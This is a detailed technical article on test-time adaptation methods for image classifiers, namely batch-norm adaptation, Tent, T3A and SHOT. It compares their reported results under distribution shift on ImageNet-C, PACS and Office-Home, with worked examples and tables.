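# Test-time adaptation on PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and the WILDS datasets

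## How a model adapts to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation is a group of machine learning techniques that adjust a trained model, or its predictions, using the unlabelled data it receives in use. The techniques are usually applied to image classification. A developer trains a network on labelled images, then uses it to classify images that look different, such as sketches instead of photographs, tissue slides from another hospital, or animals photographed by a camera not used in training. Adaptation aims to recover some of the accuracy lost because of this difference. Its best-known successes are on photographs to which researchers added noise, blur or fog. Differences that arise without such alteration are a harder test. Datasets with these differences include PACS and Office-Home, which show objects in several visual styles, the larger DomainNet, and WILDS, a set of benchmarks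 from fields such as medicine, ecology and satellite imaging.

### Distribution shift and the rule of unlabelled data

A classifier learns from pairs of an image x and a label y drawn from a joint probability distribution p(x, y). Distribution shift means that the pairs it meets later follow a different distribution. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, Xiao and Snoek (2024) sort shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. In covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same, so a dog photographed in fog is still labelled as a dog. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change. Most adaptation methods address only covariate shift, although the two usually occur together in real data. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out that camera traps differ in lighting, angle, background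 and vegetation, and also in how often each animal appears.

A domain is a group of data with a common origin or style, such as the images from one camera, the images from one hospital, or all the sketches. Koh and colleagues treat training and test data as two mixtures of domains in different proportions. In the extreme case, the mixtures share no domains, so every test image comes from a hospital or camera that is not in the training set.

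*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the strict rule that most later work follows, which is that a method may use only the trained model and the unlabelled test images. This excludes ordinary fine-tuning, which needs labels from the new domain, and classical domain adaptation, which needs the labelled training data alongside the new images. It also excludes test-time training, which adds an extra task to the original training. The rule has practical reasons. A hospital may be unable to release patient images but free to release a model trained on them, and the model is also far smaller than the images. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) gives the example of VisDA-C, an image dataset of about 7,900 megabytes, for which the trained network takes up 173 megabytes.

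The source model is the model as trained, before any adaptation, and its score is the baseline for measuring gains and losses. Researchers use the test labels only after adaptation, to count the correct predictions. Every method therefore needs a substitute for the labels, because it cannot directly check whether a prediction is wrong during adaptation. The two most common substitutes are the statistics of the network's internal features and the confidence of its predictions.

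### Batch normalization and its statistics

A convolutional network turns an image into many channels, each a grid of numbers that respond to one kind of pattern. Batch normalization is a layer that brings each channel to a common scale. For a value x in a given channel, the output is

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel, taken over all images in a batch and all positions in each image. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. During training, it stores running averages of μ and σ². In normal use, it applies these fixed averages, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

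Batch-norm adaptation replaces the stored means and variances with those of the test data. It is also called AdaBN, PredBN, BN adapt or test-time BN. The original AdaBN computed these statistics over the whole test domain. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) instead recomputed them for each batch, which requires changing one line of code.

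For example, a channel might have a stored mean of 10 and a stored variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2, with γ equal to 2 and β equal to 1. On the training images, the channel's output has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the later layers were trained on values in that range. A batch from a new domain then produces the values 13, 19, 21 and 27 in this channel.

| | 13 | 19 | 21 | 27 |
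|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics (mean 10, variance 4): normalized | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Output after scale and shift | 4 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Batch statistics (mean 20, variance 25): normalized | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Output after scale and shift | −1.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

With the stored statistics, the outputs average 11, five standard deviations above the mean of 1 that the next layer was trained to expect. Using the batch's own statistics restores the mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, and keeps the four values in the same order. Nado and colleagues observed the same effect in a real network, where the internal values drifted out of their training range on corrupted images and the new statistics brought them back.

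Replacing the stored statistics with those of the test batch removes any difference in mean and spread, whatever its cause. If a channel responds to antlers and the new batch holds mostly deer, the high mean is useful information, but the replacement removes it along with the effect of the lighting. Small batches are also a problem, because a mean over a few images is a noisy estimate. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) note that the method works best only with large enough batches. One remedy is to use a weighted average of the stored and new statistics. Nado and colleagues themselves warned in 2020 that the benefit seemed weaker under more natural kinds of shift.

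### Entropy minimization and Tent

The other stand-in for labels is confidence. A classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the entropy of such a prediction measures how evenly the probability spreads:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the classes c

For three classes, the confident prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 ≈ 0.39 with natural logarithms. The unsure prediction (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has an entropy of 0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 ≈ 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a method can compute entropy on any test image, but a confident wrong prediction gets the same low entropy as an equally confident correct one.

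Entropy minimization updates the model so that its predictions on test images become more confident. Wang and colleagues supported this approach with experiments on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted images in 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and error. Their method, Tent, combines batch-norm adaptation with gradient updates to the scale γ and shift β in every normalization layer, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Tent keeps all other parameters fixed because the weights hold the only remaining information about the training data, and changing them all freely could destroy what the model learned.

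One update runs as follows.

1. A batch of test images arrives. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64.
2. The images pass through the network. Each normalization layer computes the mean and variance of this batch and then applies its current γ and β.
3. The network outputs class probabilities, and these count as its predictions for the batch.
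4. Backpropagation computes how the entropy of these predictions would change with each γ and each β.
5. Every γ and β moves a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and the next batch meets the new values.

In the single-channel example, suppose the gradient of the entropy is −2 for γ and 1 for β, and the learning rate is 0.1. Then γ rises from 2 to 2.2 and β falls from 1 to 0.9. If the layer received the same four values again, its largest output would be 3.98 instead of 3.8. Real steps are much smaller; the learning rate on ImageNet was 0.00025.

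Because the update follows the prediction, the first batch gets the same predictions as with batch-norm adaptation alone, and the entropy step affects predictions only from the second batch on. The entropy step also takes time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on batches of 64 images. A batch took 38.7 milliseconds without adaptation, 41.1 with batch-norm adaptation and 97.1 with Tent. Nearly all of Tent's extra time came after the prediction and delayed the next batch.

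Entropy can fall without the predictions getting any better. For a single image, the easiest way to lower it is to put all the probability on whichever class already leads. Wang and colleagues guard against this by optimizing parameters shared by a whole batch of images. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a network that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy. Confidence is also a poor guide when the source model is mostly wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, Tent reduced the accuracy of a model trained on handwritten digits from 28.7% to 20.2% on photographed house numbers.

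### T3A and SHOT

T3A, introduced by Iwasawa and Matsuo in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (2021), keeps the features unchanged and rebuilds only the last layer of the network. This layer holds one weight vector per class, which acts as a template, and the model predicts the class whose template best matches the image's features. The templates come from the training domains and may fit the new one badly. T3A therefore keeps a support set for each class, which at first contains only the old template. It treats the model's own prediction for each test image as the true label, called a pseudo-label, and adds the image's features, rescaled to length one, to the support set of that class. A filter then removes members with unconfident pseudo-labels, as *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) explains. T3A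 averages the remaining members of each set to get the new template, or prototype, and assigns the image to the class whose prototype matches best. The procedure needs no gradients or batch normalization, so it runs on nearly any classifier and adds very little computation. Its main weakness is that wrong pseudo-labels pull the prototypes towards the wrong class.

SHOT does the reverse. Liang and colleagues freeze the last layer and retrain the feature extractor beneath it so that the old classifier works on the features of the new images. The loss has three parts. The first favours low entropy in each prediction, as in Tent. The second favours an average prediction that is spread across the classes, which closes the loophole described above. If two images both receive (1, 0), each prediction has zero entropy but so does their average, whereas (1, 0) and (0, 1) are just as confident and average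 to (0.5, 0.5). This diversity term favours equal class proportions even when the test data don't have them. The third part trains the model on pseudo-labels. To produce them, SHOT computes a centre for each class by averaging the features of all test images, weighted by their predicted probability for that class. It then labels each image by its nearest centre and repeats the calculation once with the new labels. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image that belongs to the second of five classes but receives the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Entropy minimization alone may make the model fully confident in the first class, but pseudo-labels based on similar test images can still move the prediction back to the second.

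### Online and offline adaptation

Tent and T3A are mainly presented as online methods, which predict each batch as it arrives and carry their updates forward to the next. SHOT was designed for offline adaptation, which makes many passes over the whole unlabelled test set before predicting anything. Yu and colleagues treat batch-norm adaptation as a separate category because its per-batch form carries nothing from one batch to the next.

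The distinction matters for any comparison. An offline method adapts to all the test images before it labels any of them, so it suits an archive of satellite pictures but not a camera that must respond at once. The same algorithm can also run either way. In the reverse of the digit test above, from house numbers to handwriting, the source model reached 81.8% accuracy, while Tent reached 87.5% in one online pass, 90.0% after one offline pass and 93.5% after a hundred. The gain from running offline was smaller on ImageNet-C, where Wang and colleagues measured 56.0% online and 57.7% offline, averaged over all levels of corruption.

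### The benchmark that made the reputation

ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Yu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The source model classified 18.2% of the images correctly, batch-norm adaptation raised this to 31.7%, and Tent to 43.8%. Mixing stored and new statistics improved on plain batch-norm adaptation by 2 percentage points, and SHOT, run offline, reached 45.1%. T3A stayed at 18.1%. It does not correct the shifted features, and with more than four in five pseudo-labels wrong, it has few correctly labelled examples for building prototypes.

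Sreeram and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the same architecture and severity and got similar figures, with accuracies of 18.2% for the source model, 31.7% for batch-norm adaptation and 42.9% for Tent. The best of their nine methods, a more recent one called CMF, reached 49.1%. The gains varied widely by type of corruption. On images with impulse noise, where random pixels flip to extreme values, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 16.7% with batch-norm adaptation and 31.3% with Tent. On brighter images, where the source model already reached 59.1%, the gains were 6.2 and 8.3 points. On defocus blur, batch-norm adaptation lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

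For all these results, researchers reset the model to its original state before each new corruption. Without resets, Tent's updates accumulate and can do serious damage, even on the kind of shift it was designed for. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, its accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.1%. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...*, found a much larger fall, to 9.6%, about half the accuracy of the unadapted source model. Both experiments used a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and the highest severity, so the difference between their results probably comes from finer settings such as the learning rate.

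### The datasets without artificial corruption

Gains on the other collections differ widely across datasets, partly because the experiments differ in design. On PACS and Office-Home, Iwasawa and Matsuo train on all domains but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. On Office-Home and DomainNet-126, a subset of DomainNet with four of its six domains, Yu and colleagues train on a single domain and test on each of the others. This gives 12 train-test pairs for four domains and generally a weaker source model. TerraIncognita, a small camera-trap collection, often appears in the same experiments as PACS and Office-Home.

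Each WILDS dataset has a fixed data split, and Koh and colleagues chose metrics to suit each dataset's intended use. iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset, uses macro F1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "zebra" predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of zebras it finds). Macro F1 averages this score over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, the metric is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate.

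| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Metric | Training and test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 styles: art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | Accuracy | Train on three, test on the fourth, in turn |
| Office-Home | 4 styles: art, clip art, product, real world | 65 everyday objects | 15,588 | Accuracy | Train on three and test on the fourth, or train on one and test on another |
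| DomainNet-126 | 4 styles: clip art, painting, real, sketch | 126 | 145,145 | Accuracy | Train on one, test on another (12 pairs) |
| TerraIncognita | 4 camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | Accuracy | Train on three, test on the fourth, in turn |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | 323 camera traps | 182 animal species | 203,029 | Macro F1 | Separate cameras, over 200 of them for training |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | 5 hospitals | 2: tumour or no tumour | 455,954 | Average accuracy | Separate hospitals |
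| RxRx1 (WILDS) | 51 experimental batches | 1,139 genetic treatments of cells | 125,510 | Accuracy | Separate batches, 33 of them for training |
| FMoW (WILDS) | 16 years × 5 world regions | 62 types of building or land use | 523,846 | Accuracy in the worst region | Train on years before 2013, test on 2016 and later; all regions in both |

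## PACS, with seven classes in four visual styles

PACS is the smallest of these datasets, and its styles are easy to tell apart. It holds 1,670 photographs, 2,048 artworks, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. It is also the style dataset on which simple adaptation helps most consistently. In experiments from 2022 and 2023 on the full dataset, batch-norm adaptation and Tent both raised average accuracy when the test images came from one style at a time, in random order and in batches of at least 64. The gain ranges from about 1 percentage point to almost 20, depending mainly on which styles the source model saw in training.

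### Gains by style

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*, trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth, with five random seeds per experiment. They compared their own method with batch-norm adaptation and Tent, so they had no incentive to overstate how well either of those performed. They used default settings, with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001, and ran Tent with two optimizers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, and Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately.

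They also adapted a second source model, trained with MixStyle, which blends the feature means and standard deviations of different training images so that the network trains on many styles between the real ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard source model | 76.4 | 75.8 | 96.0 | 67.0 | 78.8 |
| with batch-norm adaptation | 81.0 | 79.8 | 96.2 | 67.5 | 81.1 |
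| with Tent (SGD) | 81.1 | 79.6 | 96.5 | 68.2 | 81.4 |
| with Tent (Adam) | 83.5 | 81.8 | 96.8 | 71.3 | 83.4 |
| MixStyle source model | 83.9 | 79.1 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 83.1 |
| with batch-norm adaptation | 83.3 | 82.1 | 96.7 | 74.9 | 84.3 |
| with Tent (SGD) | 83.7 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 75.6 | 84.4 |
| with Tent (Adam) | 86.0 | 83.6 | 96.8 | 79.2 | 86.4 |

Batch-norm adaptation improved the standard source model by an average of 2.3 points, with nearly all of the gain on art and cartoons. Photographs had little room for improvement, and although sketches had the most, they gained only 0.5 points, less than the variation between seeds. Tent with Adam added another 3.8 points on sketches and brought the average gain to 4.6. Tent with SGD was barely better than batch-norm adaptation.

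MixStyle without adaptation was almost as accurate as the standard model with Tent (83.1% against 83.4%). Combining MixStyle and Tent added 7.6 points, less than the sum of their separate gains (8.9), so they seem to correct some of the same errors. On art, batch-norm adaptation lowered the MixStyle model's accuracy by 0.6 points.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues proposed a method that uses a few labelled images from the new style, so its results help estimate how many labelled images would give similar gains. It computes the new mean in each normalization layer as a weighted sum of the stored mean and means taken from the labelled images, does the same for the standard deviation, and learns the weights from the labels. In its simplest form, it learns 80 numbers for the whole ResNet-18, which has 9,600 scale and shift parameters. Starting from the standard source model, it reached 81.6% with one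 labelled image per class, 85.8% with five and 87.6% with ten. Tent with Adam therefore did better than this method with one labelled image per class but worse than it did with five.

In *DomainAdaptor*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023) found a similar average gain but a different distribution over the styles. They also used a ResNet-18 trained on three styles, and their source model was about as accurate, at 79.4%. Online Tent raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average, close to the 4.6 above, but by 10.0 points on sketches and only 1.1 on art, compared with 4.3 and 7.1 in the earlier experiment. Batch-norm adaptation alone lowered accuracy on art by 1.9 points, whereas the earlier experiment had found a gain of 4.6. The batch size was 64 rather than 128, but this is unlikely to be the reason, since the same change shifted the accuracy of the MixStyle model with batch-norm adaptation by only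 0.2 points. Because two source models of nearly equal accuracy behaved so differently, a result for a single style of PACS is a poor guide to how another model will behave.

### Source models trained on a single style

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the TTAB benchmark, reports much larger gains. On PACS, the source model's error fell from 39.5% to 27.6% with batch-norm adaptation and to 22.7% with online Tent, accuracy gains of 11.9 and 16.8 points. Online SHOT had the lowest error, at 17.8%, and T3A reached 31.0%. Only MEMO, which adapts the model to altered copies of each test image, clearly failed, with error rising to 75.5% when it carried its updates forward.

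The source model was a ResNet-50 with 60.5% accuracy, which is low for this dataset. Zhang, Qi and colleagues reached 84.4% with the same architecture trained on three styles. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report 79.8% for standard training on several domains in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*. Zhao and colleagues also trained their source model to predict how far an image had been rotated, but this probably did not lower its accuracy. When Zhang, Qi and colleagues added the same kind of task to a ResNet-18's training, its accuracy on PACS was 1.5 points higher than without it.

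A more likely reason is that the network saw only one style in training. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many styles they trained on, but *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It is a benchmark for phones and other small devices that uses the weights released with TTAB. Danilowski and colleagues describe their PACS network as trained on photographs alone, and in another test they transfer from sketches to art.

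Zhang, Qi and colleagues also adapted a source model trained only on photographs. Its accuracy was 59.1% on art, 25.8% on cartoons and 29.8% on sketches. Tent raised these figures to 67.5%, 62.2% and 43.7%, an average gain of 19.6 points. In the same paper, Tent's average gain on art, cartoons and sketches was 5.5 points for source models trained on three styles.

| Experiment | Styles in training | Source model accuracy (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (points) | Tent, online (points) |
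|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Three | 78.8 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues, ResNet-18 with MixStyle | Three, blended | 83.1 | +1.2 | +3.3 |
| Zhang, Qi and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Three | 79.4 | +1.0 | +4.1 |
| Zhang, Qi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Three | 84.4 | +0.9 | +4.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Probably one | 60.5 | +11.9 | +16.8 |
| Zhang, Qi and colleagues, trained on photographs | One | 38.2 (without photographs) | not reported | +19.6 |

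Tuning cannot explain the whole difference. Zhao and colleagues used test labels to choose Tent's learning rate and number of steps, which favours Tent. But batch-norm adaptation has neither setting, and its gain was still five times as large as in the experiment by Zhang, Shen and colleagues. Having more errors to correct does not fully explain it either, because batch-norm adaptation also removed a larger share of them, 30% in TTAB compared with 11% for the standard ResNet-18.

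The source model's weakness therefore explains most of the larger gain, if "weak" means trained on a narrow range of styles. Low accuracy itself seems to matter less. The ResNet-50 trained on three styles was 5 points more accurate than the corresponding ResNet-18, and Tent improved both by about the same amount. A large gain also doesn't imply a good final model. After adaptation, the network trained on photographs averaged 57.8% on the other three styles, far below the 73.8% that networks trained on three styles achieved without adaptation.

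### Why PACS gains and other datasets lose

Zhang, Qi and colleagues also tested the same methods on Office-Home, MiniDomainNet (a subset of DomainNet) and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs with five classes in common. Each time, they trained on all domains but one. Most existing methods, including batch-norm adaptation with a ResNet-18, improved on the source model only on PACS.

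| Dataset | Classes | Source model accuracy (%) | With batch-norm adaptation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 79.4 | 80.4 | +1.0 |
| VLCS | 5 | 75.8 | 69.4 | −6.3 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 64.6 | 63.4 | −1.2 |
| MiniDomainNet | 126 | 65.1 | 64.2 | −0.9 |

To explain this, they measured how much the feature statistics vary during training. The variance was 1.08 on PACS and between 0.05 and 0.78 on the other three. They argue that a network trained on varied statistics learns to work with many different means and variances, so it can still work when adaptation replaces the stored values with those of a test batch. A network trained on more uniform statistics lacks this tolerance, so the replacement does more harm than good.

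Four datasets are weak evidence for this. The highest of the other three values, 0.78, is much closer to the PACS value than to the lowest, yet batch-norm adaptation reduced accuracy on all three datasets. The comparison between source models is also evidence against it. MixStyle, which deliberately makes the training statistics more varied, halved the gain from batch-norm adaptation, and the largest gains came with training on one style, which presumably makes the statistics less varied. Variance in training therefore looks unlikely to be the main cause, though nobody measured it in those models.

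Zhang, Qi and colleagues offer another explanation in the same paper. Images within one style of PACS resemble each other, so a batch gives a good estimate of the style's statistics, and the styles are far apart, so there is more to correct. This fits their measurements on sketches well. The statistics of a sketch batch were 3.25 units from the stored ones, about three times the distance for art or photographs, while no single sketch was more than 0.06 units from its batch. The explanation fits cartoons badly, because they gained from adaptation in both ResNet-18 experiments even though they were the closest to the stored statistics (0.27) and included the images furthest from their own batch (5.4). A large gap between domains is also not a sufficient explanation by itself, because the paper counts MiniDomainNet among the datasets that have one.

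I expect the explanation based on distance between styles to hold up better than the other, because it also predicts a larger gain for a model trained only on photographs.

 

### Mixing stored and new statistics

DomainAdaptor itself uses a weighted average of stored and new statistics, and computes the weight α of the stored ones afresh for each layer and batch:

α = 1 − average over the images of d(stored, batch) / [d(image, batch) + d(image, stored)]

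Here d is the distance between two sets of statistics. Suppose the batch is 3 units from the stored statistics, and each image is 0.1 from the batch and 3 from the stored statistics. The fraction is 3/3.1, so α is about 0.03 and the layer relies almost entirely on the new statistics. If the batch is only 0.3 units from the stored statistics, and each image is 1.0 from the batch and 1.1 from the stored statistics, α is 0.86 and the layer relies mostly on the stored statistics.

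On PACS, this mixture raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.4% to 83.4% without any gradient steps, four times the gain from plain batch-norm adaptation. It also turned the losses on the other three datasets into gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points. The formula for α contributed little, since a fixed weight of 0.7 gave 83.6% on PACS. Much of the harm from batch-norm adaptation seems to come from discarding the stored statistics completely.

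Adding gradient updates to the mixture caused a new problem. When γ and β change in the early layers, the features that reach the later layers change too, but the stored part of the mixture still describes the old features. In one test on PACS, accuracy fell to 59.5%. Zhang, Qi and colleagues solved this by moving the stored statistics into the scale and shift before the update. With s for stored and t for test batch, the new values are

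γ′ = γ · σₜ / √(α·σₛ² + (1 − α)·σₜ²)

β′ = β + γ′ · α · (μₜ − μₛ) / σₜ

The layer then normalizes with the batch statistics alone and at first gives the same output as the mixture. In the single-channel example from the previous section, with α at 0.5, γ′ is 2.63 and β′ is 3.63. The four outputs average 3.63, which is between the average of 11 with the stored statistics and 1 with the batch statistics.

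The update is a variant of entropy minimization. Very confident predictions produce almost no gradient, so the method first divides the network's scores by a number above 1, called a temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. One update per batch, discarded afterwards, raised accuracy on PACS by 5.6 points to 85.0%. A source model trained with randomized feature styles started at 85.9% and gained only 1.2 points, in line with the results for MixStyle.

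### Small batches and frozen models

The gains on PACS disappear when batches are very small. Zhang, Shen and colleagues repeated their test of the MixStyle model with several batch sizes. Without adaptation, the model's accuracy is 83.1%.

| Images per batch | Batch-norm adaptation (%) | Tent with Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| 32 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| 64 | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| 128 | 84.3 | 86.4 |

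Both methods performed worse than no adaptation when given eight images. Zhang, Qi and colleagues found that batch-norm adaptation with four images reduced their ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.4% to 68.4%.

Tent also needs a long run of images from the same style, because most of its gain over batch-norm adaptation on PACS comes from accumulated updates. When Zhang, Qi and colleagues reset the model after every 64 images, Tent reached 80.8%, hardly more than batch-norm adaptation. It reached 81.8% with a reset every 512 images and 83.5% with a reset only at the end of each style.

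In 2025, Danilowski and colleagues tested adaptation under conditions closer to those on a phone. They adapted the ResNet-50 trained on photographs to a limited number of images from a style. They then froze the model and used it to classify all the images in that style, so it could not use the statistics of each new batch. SHOT reached up to 2.05 times the source model's accuracy, but SAR, a more cautious version of entropy minimization, never exceeded 1.06 times. With only 128 images to adapt to, no method exceeded 1.17 times.

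SAR had done as well as Tent in TTAB, with an error of 22.7%. The loss of batch statistics is a plausible reason for the difference, since batch-norm adaptation alone accounted for 11.9 points of Tent's 16.8-point improvement in TTAB.

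## Office-Home, with 65 classes of everyday objects

Office-Home has four visual styles, like PACS, but 65 classes instead of seven, including mugs, bikes and chairs. It consists of 2,427 artworks, 4,365 clip art images, 4,439 product pictures and 4,357 photographs of objects in everyday surroundings, a style called "real world". Simple adaptation methods improve accuracy much less here than on PACS. Batch-norm adaptation leaves average accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, and online Tent adds between 0.5 and 2 percentage points. The best offline methods add almost 10 points to the same source model's accuracy.

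### Thirteen methods on twelve pairs of styles

In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared 13 methods on all 12 pairs of a training style and a test style. Their source model is a ResNet-50 with an extra layer, called a bottleneck, between the features and the classifier. Nearly all the online and per-batch methods received batches of 64 images, in a fixed order. They chose each method's settings by a grid search on the first pair, art to clip art, and kept them for the other 11.

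The source model averaged 59.8%. Batch-norm adaptation lowered this to 59.3%, while Tent raised it to 61.7%. Tent's gain over the source model was 1.9 points, compared with 25.6 on ImageNet-C. T3A was the best online method, at 63.8%.

Two refinements of Tent, EATA and SAR, did worse than Tent, although both had beaten it on ImageNet-C. EATA minimizes entropy only on selected images, mainly those with confident predictions, and keeps the weights close to their original values. It reached 60.7%, and SAR, which also filters out low-confidence predictions, reached 60.3%. A shortage of updates is unlikely to be the main reason. Each style fills only 38 to 70 batches, which limits how much methods that filter images can learn, but when Yu and colleagues ran the methods for ten passes, EATA rose only to 61.2% and SAR fell to 59.9%.

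### Gains and losses by pair

Batch-norm adaptation lowers accuracy only slightly on average, but that average combines much larger gains and losses. The table gives the source model's accuracy and the change with each method. "Mixed" means a weighted average of stored and new statistics, and NRC is an offline method.

| Training → test style | Source model (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (points) | Mixed (points) | Tent (points) | T3A (points) | NRC (points) |
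|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art → clip art | 46.1 | −2.8 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 | +9.3 |
| Art → product | 65.6 | −5.2 | 0.0 | −2.4 | +7.6 | +11.7 |
| Art → real world | 73.8 | −2.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +3.2 | +5.3 |
| Clip art → art | 51.8 | +2.3 | +1.9 | +5.3 | +3.7 | +13.3 |
| Clip art → product | 61.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +6.2 | +13.6 |
| Clip art → real world | 63.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.9 | +13.5 |
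| Product → art | 52.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +3.7 | +4.4 | +9.7 |
| Product → clip art | 41.9 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +4.7 | +3.2 | +12.8 |
| Product → real world | 72.7 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +3.0 | +6.6 |
| Real world → art | 65.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +3.9 |
| Real world → clip art | 45.6 | +2.1 | +3.5 | +6.2 | +4.0 | +11.2 |
| Real world → product | 78.0 | −2.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | 59.8 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.9 | +4.0 | +9.8 |

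Batch-norm adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 60.4% for the network trained on art and tested on product images, and raised it from 51.8% to 54.1% for the one trained on clip art and tested on art. The average loss comes entirely from the networks trained on art, which lost an average of 3.4 points, while the other nine pairs gained an average of 0.5 points. Art is the smallest training set, at little more than half the size of the others. This may have made those networks more fragile, but the benchmark did not test this by varying the amount of training data.

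Tent's entropy step improved on plain batch-norm adaptation for all 12 pairs, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. Tent ended below the source model on only three pairs, and on each of these the new batch-norm statistics had already lowered performance by at least 2.3 points. Tent's losses on Office-Home therefore come from the batch-norm part of the method.

Results for single pairs also depend on the particular network. *A Tale of Two Experts* (2025) reports scores for another unadapted ResNet-50 on the same pairs. Its average, 59.2%, is close to that of Yu and colleagues' network, but it scored 43.7% on art to clip art, compared with 46.1% for theirs. If adaptation changes the score on one pair by one or two points, that is therefore weak evidence of what it would do to a different source model.

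### Whether the feature statistics change too little

Yu and colleagues suggest that batch-norm adaptation fails on Office-Home because the means and variances in the normalization layers change less than they do under artificial corruption. They give the same reason for its modest gain of 2.3 points on DomainNet-126. They report no measurements of these changes, and their results only partly support this explanation.

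If the statistics hardly changed, replacing them would mostly add noise, since a batch of 64 images gives an imprecise estimate. Noise could cause a small loss on every pair, but it can't explain why five pairs gained. The mixed statistics are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they raised average accuracy to 60.9%, with a gain of 3.5 points on real world to clip art and no loss above 0.2 points on any pair. As with the mixture of Zhang, Qi and colleagues, the new statistics evidently contain a useful correction, and the harm comes from discarding the stored ones.

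Later measurements also show clear differences between the styles. *PAS* (2026) reports distances between the ResNet-50 features of each pair of styles. One of its measures, the A-distance, depends on how well a simple classifier can tell two domains apart:

A-distance = 2 · (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. For art and clip art it was 1.88, an error of about 3%. The smallest distance, between art and real world, was 1.33, an error of about 17%. These are distances between features, not between the statistics of each normalization layer, so they don't directly refute the explanation, but they make it hard to believe that little changes inside the network.

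Adaptation can also help in one direction between two styles and hurt in the other, even though the distance between them is the same. Batch-norm adaptation lost 5.2 points from art to product but gained 1.6 from product to art. Between art and clip art, the changes were −2.8 and +2.3. The size of the shift therefore can't be all that determines whether the method helps, and the source model must matter too. A smaller change in the statistics could still explain why the gains are so far below those on ImageNet-C, but it does not explain the losses.

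### Why T3A does better here

T3A was the best online method on Office-Home and did not lower accuracy on any of the 12 pairs, although it had no effect on ImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues point out that the other online methods build on batch-norm adaptation and share its failures. T3A keeps the stored statistics, so it could gain 7.6 points on art to product, where replacing them lowered accuracy the most. It also starts from better pseudo-labels on Office-Home, where about 60% are correct, than on ImageNet-C, where 18% are.

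Yu and colleagues also credit the bottleneck layer, which they think makes the features more informative. The layer is probably not essential, because Zhao and colleagues describe their network only as a ResNet-50, and T3A still reduced its error from 39.2% to 35.7%.

### Results with other source models

The TTAB benchmark of Zhao and colleagues agrees closely with that of Yu and colleagues on the basic methods. In TTAB, the baseline error was 39.2%, compared with 39.6% for batch-norm adaptation and 37.6% for online Tent. Batch-norm adaptation had gained 11.9 points on PACS in the same benchmark. The source models were weak on both datasets, so a weak source model is not enough to make batch-norm adaptation work.

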